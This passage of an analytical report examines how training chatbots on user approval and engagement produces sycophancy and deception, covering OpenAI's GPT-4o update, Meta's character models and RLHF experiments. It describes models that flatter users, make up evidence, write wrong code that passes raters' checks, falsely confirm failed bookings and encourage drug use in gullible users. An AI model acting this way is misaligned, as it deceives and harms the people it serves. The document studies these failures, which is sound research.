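The complaints that exposed the fault also came from users, so self-report itself can't be the problem. These users were describing the chatbot's general manner, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. Some were deliberately testing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Anyone who reads that exchange afterwards is judging praise for someone else's idea, which is closer to third-party assessment than to rating one's own conversation. However, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, not a representative sample, and most users may have continued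 to like the update.

### The testers whom OpenAI overruled

Expert testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", was the only check that counted against the update. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. A member of the team said that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. If that is right, OpenAI had a fairly specific description of the problem before launch.

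The update had good test results, but a few testers disliked how it felt. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The choice was more defensible than it looks now, because a few subjective impressions are weak evidence and OpenAI has not said how often its testers object to updates that turn out fine.

Weak evidence about whether an update is sycophantic can be more useful for detecting sycophancy than strong evidence that users like the update. Suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that users approve of 90% of updates whether they are sycophantic or not. Their approval then leaves the probability of sycophancy at 10%, however many users took part. Suppose also that the testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. An objection then triples the odds of sycophancy, from 1:9 to 1:3, and raises the probability to 25%. These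 figures are invented, but they show why the A/B result was not a reason to dismiss the testers' objection. If flattery makes users more likely to approve, a good A/B result makes sycophancy slightly more probable.

### How much the thumbs ratings were to blame

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It named several changes that may have contributed to the sycophancy, including the use of thumbs-up data, and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

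The case against the ratings is nevertheless fairly strong. OpenAI acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers, and Meta has reported a similar problem with thumbs-up data from its own chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the OpenAI teams that examined HH afterwards concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. The company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. GG dated from late March, before the April update introduced the additional thumbs reward, so that reward can explain at most the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH. OpenAI could measure the reward's share of that increase by training the same update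 without it and comparing the two models, but it reported no such experiment in either statement. The thumbs ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but have not been shown to be its only cause.

The A/B test would have failed even if memory or fresher data had caused all the flattery, because users would have rated the result the same way. It is harder to say whether this was signal degradation in the strict sense. OpenAI didn't publish figures from the A/B test or any measure of benefit to users before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the link between ratings and benefit weakened.

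### What OpenAI promised

On 2 May OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. The second promise was the most important change, because it committed OpenAI to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

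Volunteers' feedback is another self-report, from people who are probably keener on ChatGPT than most. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is also a self-report, and it stops being a held-out measure once OpenAI uses it to shape its models.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but described neither the changes nor the measures. It also said that the company still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. When staff have to raise the return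 rate, it is a poor check on whether they are raising it in the right way.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI has published much more about sycophancy and risky replies than about lasting benefit. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing report for OpenAI's next default model, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also randomly sampled replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This testing was much better than April's because it examined what the model wrote as well as whether users liked it.

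However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and it did not say whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, part of the reported improvement may come from the model learning to flatter in ways the grader cannot recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that reducing blatant sycophancy is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against the visible kind may eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice.

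An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), supports the direction of OpenAI's result. It reports that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The findings are compatible because the audit tested conversations that can feed delusions, whereas OpenAI sampled ordinary traffic. The audit also compared early-October results from OpenAI's developer interface with a benchmark's mid-August results. GPT-4o's behaviour was about the same, but GPT-5's had completely reversed, so a score from launch day may soon be out of date.

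In October 2025 OpenAI reported on a further update to GPT-5 using three kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers emotional reliance, which OpenAI was adding to its standard safety tests, along with self-harm and severe mental health symptoms. The table converts its results into percentage reductions in undesirable replies:

| Topic | Real conversations, against an earlier GPT-5 | Automated tests, against an earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
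|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement on every topic. The comparison is rough, because they judged different conversations and compared the update with a different model. They also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But we would expect this pattern if the automated tests are too close to the training. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance, so a model can get better at following the guides than at satisfying clinicians. The clinicians were not fully independent either, because members of the same network had written ideal answers for OpenAI.

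OpenAI has also begun to look for faults that its tests weren't designed to find. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, then look for anything the chatbot had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. Sheahan states that OpenAI does not optimise for users' mood, which helps to keep it informative. The method is a weak check on sycophancy because it starts from users who become unhappy, and flattery mostly makes people feel better.

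More recently, the published tests have moved away from sycophancy. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contain no separate sycophancy score. They report how the model handles emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, uses the same tests. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI launched the model, saying that undesirable replies had not increased in online experiments and that it would investigate why the two results disagreed.

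This resembles April 2025 in that good results from real users outweighed a warning from another test. The online measure was better this time because it counted undesirable replies instead of users' approval. But OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only about 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In an experiment with 100,000 users, that would be about 150 people a week, too few to detect a modest deterioration reliably.

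Outside evaluators now provide some of the evidence that was missing in 2025. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models from several companies. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes responded poorly to less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that Transluce also found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The following month, OpenAI released its own benchmark, written with more than 80 licensed experts and described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). It extends the testing from emergencies to everyday stress and difficult relationships, where the danger of a chatbot that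 simply takes the user's side is harder to recognise.

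## Meta's social chatbots: predicted approval checked against user behaviour

Meta can check its AI characters without asking anyone's opinion, by counting how often people chat with them and how much they write. People create and share these characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and company. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of the language model behind them, using a repeated cycle that Nie and colleagues call CharacterFlywheel. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. Version 12 got the highest score of any version from one of Meta's reward models, but users wrote to it less than to the version it was meant to replace.

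### How Meta trained and tested each version

Each cycle begins with conversations from the previous version. Trained annotators compare two possible replies and choose the more engaging one, and a preference model trained on their choices supplies the main reward. Nie and colleagues rely on annotators because they can control the quality of the annotations, whereas data on users' behaviour stays noisy even after heavy filtering. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training a model on the content of feedback that users write in the chat helped it with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

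Meta also trained separate models to predict how users would react to a reply. It tried five and kept two, which predict whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Before testing a new version on the public, Meta gives it and its predecessor the same prompts and counts how often a reward model scores the new reply higher. This share is the *win rate*, and 50% means no improvement. After the launch Meta tracked one win rate for internal traffic, meaning conversations held by its contractors and staff, and another for user traffic. (One caption in the report attributes them to two reward models, each trained on one kind of traffic, though parts of the text read as if the difference lay only in the prompts.)

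The final check is a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each version. Meta measures two kinds of engagement:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days with any engagement / days in the test)

depth = total engagement in the group / number of users who engaged at all

Depth seems to count messages, since the appendix mentions users' "total sends". Suppose four of a group's ten users chat, on 7, 3, 2 and 2 of the seven days. Breadth is then 14/70, or 20%. If the four send 260 messages in total, depth is 65. Meta reports the *lift*, which is the percentage difference between the new version's figure and the old one's.

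Depth can mislead if read alone, because it leaves out everyone who never engages. If the two lightest users in the example had each sent ten messages and then stopped chatting, depth would rise from 65 to 120 even though nobody was writing more. Breadth would fall to 14%, showing that fewer people were chatting.

### The failure of version 12

Even before the launch, the reward model seemed to overestimate how much people would prefer each new version. When Meta had people compare each version with the one before, they preferred the new one 51.3% of the time on average, while the reward model rated it better 56.3% of the time. The two comparisons used different conversations, so the gap is only a rough measure of the overestimate, but the reward model's figure was higher for all six versions. Meta didn't make these human comparisons after the launch, when it could test on real users instead.

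| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Breadth lift (95% interval) | Depth lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.38% (−1.70 to 0.95) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.73% (0.71 to 2.76) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.09% (0.94 to 3.25) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.47% (3.47 to 5.48) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
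| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% (−0.40 to 0.48) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.12% (1.56 to 2.68) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.41% (−0.12 to 0.94) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their figures show that six did, because version 8 had a slightly negative breadth lift. Only four versions have intervals above zero for both measures.

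Version 12's win rate on user traffic rose to 70.7%, which on its own suggested the biggest improvement yet. Its win rate on internal traffic fell to 43.7%, the lowest of any version. In the A/B test, breadth changed by +0.05% and depth by −2.9%. The drop in depth was small, and its interval only just excludes zero, but the previous version had raised depth by 18.2% and the reward model had predicted further progress.

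Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. In their account, reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model judged unreliably, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Their other data make this plausible, because Meta's reward models went out of date quickly. A model trained on annotations up to 23 September 2024 agreed with the annotators 72.5% of the time on that month's batch of logged conversations, but only 57.2% on October's. On conversations the annotators held themselves, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

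It is less clear what users disliked about version 12. The report mentions aggressive use of emojis, but according to its appendix, 16.7% of version 12's replies contained emojis, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 20.2% for version 10. Meta's other quality measures also showed little sign of a problem. Replies stayed about the same length and needless refusals became rarer, though the share of cooperative replies fell from 90.5% to 87.9%.

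### What disagreement between reward models can reveal

The 27-point gap between the two win rates was a warning because both were supposed to measure the same thing. If version 12 had become more engaging, both should have risen. The gap showed that at least one of them was wrong, but not which one.

Experiments at Google explain why such gaps appear during training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when the researchers used one model to pick the best of many outputs, the others rated those picks lower than it did. Reinforcement learning reduced the agreement between the models further. A chatbot optimised for one model's score learns to exploit quirks specific to that model.

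Some errors, however, were common to all the models. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and averaging several reward models didn't stop them because every model in the group liked the format. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot expose a shared error. Suppose that each of J reward models gives a score equal to the reply's true quality, plus an error that all the models share, plus an independent error of its own. Then:

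variance of the error in the average score = Var(shared error) + Var(own error) / J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) × Var(own error)

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. With two models and both variances equal to 1, the average score has an error variance of 1.5 and the expected disagreement is 0.5. If the shared error's variance rises to 4, the average score's error variance rises to 4.5, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared error. A set of good replies can get the same scores as a set that all the models overrate by the same amount. Detecting the error therefore requires an outside measure, which for Meta was the A/B test.

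Meta also had a second reward model for user traffic, which compared two replies instead of scoring each separately. It gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8%, so it also rated the failed version favourably. All of Meta's preference models started from the same Llama 3.1 model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a common starting point are especially likely to share errors. Adding more judges of the same kind may therefore add little information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges answering 1,000 questions provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

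After version 12, Meta began to treat a wide gap between the win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a sign of overfitting. It also adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. A high win rate can be a warning sign because, if a reward model overrates replies most when training optimizes hardest for its scores, its highest scores are the least reliable.

The case for a 65% limit is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest breadth gain of all. Version 11, at 66.5%, also did very well. A strict limit would have blocked both, along with version 12. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 much more clearly, since it was at most 11 points for every other version. Still, one failure is too few to set a threshold for either measure. Both win rates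 come from offline tests, so Meta could have seen the gap before the A/B test, but the report presents it as a lesson learned afterwards.

The eight versions also don't show that win rates predict engagement well in general. Correlations calculated from the table are 0.50 between the user-traffic win rate and the breadth lift, and 0.11 between the user-traffic win rate and the depth lift. For the internal win rate, both correlations are about 0.5. With eight versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so these figures are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

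### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on predicted thumbs

Nie and colleagues conclude that the models that predict thumbs-up and continued chat are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, although in a small study their scores correlated highly with those of the preference model and rose from version 7 to version 12. The correlation did not show that the models would remain accurate once a chatbot was trained to raise their scores. If the upward trend includes version 12, as the report's wording suggests, these models, like the preference model, also gave version 12 a higher score than version 7, even though version 12 failed.

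One of the four reasons Nie and colleagues give is that approval comes late. Users often ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor learns to favour long answers over questions. Meta's reinforcement learning method makes this harder to correct because it improves only the last reply in a fixed conversation, so a good question gets no reward for the better answer it would have made possible two turns later. Training on predicted approval can therefore make a chatbot ask fewer questions. In the experiment with heart reactions on Meta's general chatbot, Han and colleagues found that both versions trained on predicted hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

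Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people say thanks and good night. The predictor therefore learns to reward pleasantries and flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The heart-trained chatbot's needless goodbyes were an extreme case. In one example from Han and colleagues, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

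Another difficulty is that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses of the chatbot, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose users approve of 90% of rated replies in one use and 60% in another, with equal numbers of ratings in each. A model that predicts approval based only on the use, regardless of the reply's quality, will still correlate about 0.35 with the ratings. It can't help choose between two replies to the same message, because it gives both the same score.

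Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect in an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four replies each. The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing replies by the judge's scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved.

The mood of earlier messages causes a similar error. A user who has been cheerful for ten turns will probably like the next reply, so the predictor can do well by relying on the user's mood and giving little weight to the reply. Mood and type of use therefore make a predictor look more accurate than it is at evaluating replies. Late approval and friendly endings are more directly harmful because they reward the chatbot for something it can easily do more of.

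Removing a bias from the reward model may not keep it out of the chatbot's replies. When Meta hid all emojis from its reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns.

Meta now uses the two predictors only to help rank candidate replies. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and the best-ranked one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This still optimises for predicted approval, but less strongly, since it can only pick from replies that existing models write. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, as another safeguard.

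### What engagement can and cannot validate

The A/B test revealed the problem with version 12 because people wrote to it less. It would not have revealed faults that made people write more, just as OpenAI's usage figures did not reveal the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

Nie and colleagues define their goal as greater engagement breadth and depth, so a randomised test of real behaviour is a good measure for Meta's purposes. It can show whether the preference model predicts use, but not whether the extra use is good for anyone. The report describes the characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, yet it gives no results for loneliness, mood or life satisfaction.

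Meta used engagement to guide development, so it was not a held-out measure. Meta switched to a different reinforcement learning method because it raised breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test. It also found that training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6%. It trained one of its predictors to recognise replies that keep people chatting. After 15 rounds of this, high engagement partly reflects Meta's efforts to increase it.

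A chatbot can also raise engagement by making it hard to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps that answered users' farewells with emotionally manipulative messages. Users stayed longer and wrote more after saying goodbye, in some cases up to 14 times as much. Those extra messages would raise Meta's depth measure, so training on engagement could teach a chatbot the same tactics. In Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies*, one expert suggests that time spent with an AI companion is likely to be a key sign of unhealthy use. If so, the 19.4% rise in depth for version 13 could be a reason for concern.

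A randomised trial in Britain comes closer than breadth and depth to settling which reading is right. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Meta had built its characters. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to present itself as a friend. They then assigned 2,028 adults to different settings and had them hold short conversations with the model every weekday for four weeks.

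On 100-point scales, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and their wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. After a month, the two groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). A company that measured only appeal and demand would have chosen the relationship-seeking chatbot, even though there was no sign that it benefited users.

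The trial doesn't show that Meta's versions had the same effect. Kirk and colleagues set the schedule of conversations, so they measured how much people wanted to continue, not how much they would have chatted if free to choose. They measured health with questionnaires too. When they added a behavioural test, in which people could take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly on average.

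The trial also suggests that a week is too short for an A/B test. In the first session the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4. At a steady rate of decline, it would still have been about 9.5 points after five sessions, the equivalent of one working week, so a seven-day test would mostly have captured the early appeal. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, mainly aimed to increase the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. Because that is expensive to measure, it used average conversation length as a stand-in, which could again reflect early appeal rather than lasting use.

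Meta has since suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it builds a new version with parental controls. According to Social Media Today's *Meta Bans Teen Access to AI Bot Characters*, the suspension followed concerns that chatbots were giving teenagers dangerous guidance on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Such conversations count towards breadth and depth in the same way as any others.

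## Two training experiments in which the true outcome was known

OpenAI and Meta could count how often users approved of a reply, but not how often they approved of something false, because most conversations have no answer key. In 2024, two groups trained language models on tasks where they knew the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, used reading questions and programming problems with known answers. Williams and colleagues simulated conversations, so they knew, for instance, that the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket had failed. Both groups used models that were small at the time and are now long out of date. A later re-examination has cast serious doubt on part of Wen and colleagues' evidence, although related experiments support the general pattern.

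### Questions and programs with an answer key

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against predicted human ratings. Wen and colleagues asked whether it makes a model better at a task or only better at looking right.

In the question-answering task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The answer key came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

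The rewards used in training imitated human judgement instead of using the full answer key. For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with two reward models. The general one learned from nearly 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of arguments about reading questions.

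The programming experiment had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters. The answer key also includes those two tests, so it was not fully held out. That overlap should have raised accuracy, so it is more telling that accuracy barely changed.

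Paid raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 question-answering raters had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The ten programming raters, students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

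| Setup | Raters' approval | True accuracy | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | Little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | Little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The accuracy figure in the first row comes from *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reproduces the result. The last column gives the raters' false-positive rate on only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same problems.

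Before training, raters approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs, which is the baseline gap. Training raised that share by 18 to 24 percentage points. This increase is signal degradation in the strict sense, which OpenAI's published data on the GPT-4o update could not establish.

The table also shows which outputs gained the extra approvals. Let w be the increase in approvals of wrong outputs and c the increase in approvals of correct ones, per 100 outputs. If accuracy stays about the same, each extra approval of a wrong output adds an error, and each extra approval of a correct one removes an error:

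w + c = increase in approval

w − c = increase in the raters' error rate

For programming, w + c is 14.3 and w − c is 14.4, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, w is about 8 and c about 1. With the task-specific reward model, w is 10.8 and c is −4.8, so raters became more likely to approve wrong answers and less likely to approve correct ones. Their error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

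The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The effect was also widespread, with error rates rising for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup.

### How the errors became harder to spot

Before training, many of the model's arguments for wrong answers were easy to dismiss. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and some of the invented evidence was nonsense. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more plausible. In one example, the model made up figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even raters who looked them up.

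Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. In one such case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program, which the rater correctly rejected, passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated loops, so raters had to rely on their tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

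The reward models were not trained on the question-answering raters' verdicts, so the raters' approval was a held-out measure, but it shared the reward models' errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had identified bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

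In a further experiment, they used the answer key as the reward. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that imitating human judgement, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made the errors more convincing.

### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had intended to build on the experiment, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report two serious problems in the code for question answering. First, the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was. Second, the language model received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough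 information to answer the question.

A model in that position can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%.

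Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their own experiments doesn't fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. The older model or its prompts must therefore have contributed to that pattern. Their criterion is also stricter than the original finding, which was that approval rose while accuracy stayed the same. They were looking for what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation does harm, and a model stuck at chance could still show the weak form.

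Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters cannot check long documents either. This is partly convincing, because their own raters had three minutes for a 15-minute read. But those raters could look up a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The original paper also never mentions that the code shortened the passages. Its appendix omits the passage from the reward models' listed inputs, but also from the language model's, so readers had no way to recognise the problem.

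The programming result is better supported because its reward came from running real tests, but it also has problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human ratings.

The measurements of the raters still stand, because people did approve more wrong answers from the trained models. It is less certain how often a competently run training process would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback.

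### False claims about products

A later experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the objection that the model lacked the facts, because it tested shopping assistants that had access to a table of product features. The user could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The cheapest product had the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the remaining third, the table did not show whether the product had it. The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF training for immediate user satisfaction.

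| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three kinds of scenario were equally common, the table also shows how often a shopper could trust the assistant's claim that a product had the feature. Before training, the facts it had supported 73% of these claims (87.5 out of 120.2). After training, they supported only 39% (97.8 out of 250.2). Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers in a multiple-choice test. Training seemed to affect what the assistant told shoppers much more than what it could report in the test.

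This partly answers Chandna and colleagues, since the model made false claims even when it had the correct information. But the users could not check a claim before rating it, so here too the reward could not depend on whether the claim was true. All these experiments are consistent with the view that training on approval is most dangerous when raters cannot see the facts that would settle the question.

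*RLHS* (2025) compared satisfaction ratings with how well purchases met users' needs. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit to users fell sharply. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, the benefit rose instead. Liang and colleagues tested models from *RLHS*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

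Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, of four types:

- In *therapy talk*, users want encouragement for a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use.
- In *booking assistance*, users ask for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that they cannot see.
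- In *action advice*, users are unsure whether to try something risky.
- In *political questions*, users reveal their opinions and ask for the chatbot's view.

In each training round, the chatbot wrote one or two replies per conversation, and a simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

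Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant told users that a failed booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot encouraged people to take drugs or steal. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The outcome was clearest in booking assistance, where any claim of success was false, and in action advice, where the simulation recorded whether the user took the risk. For therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, but this third-party assessment also missed one kind of problem.

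### When only 2% of users reward harm

Not everyone who confides in a chatbot about an addiction is likely to reward it for encouraging the addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. *Gameable* users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others, described as independent, did not.

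Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently is the only way to get the highest possible ratings from both.

The researchers illustrated the difference with two versions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking some to stay awake at work. The chatbot, which had trained with 10% gameable users, urged him to take the drug when his profile described him as dependent on its guidance. When his profile described him as willing to explore other ways of managing stress, the chatbot praised his progress and suggested alternatives.

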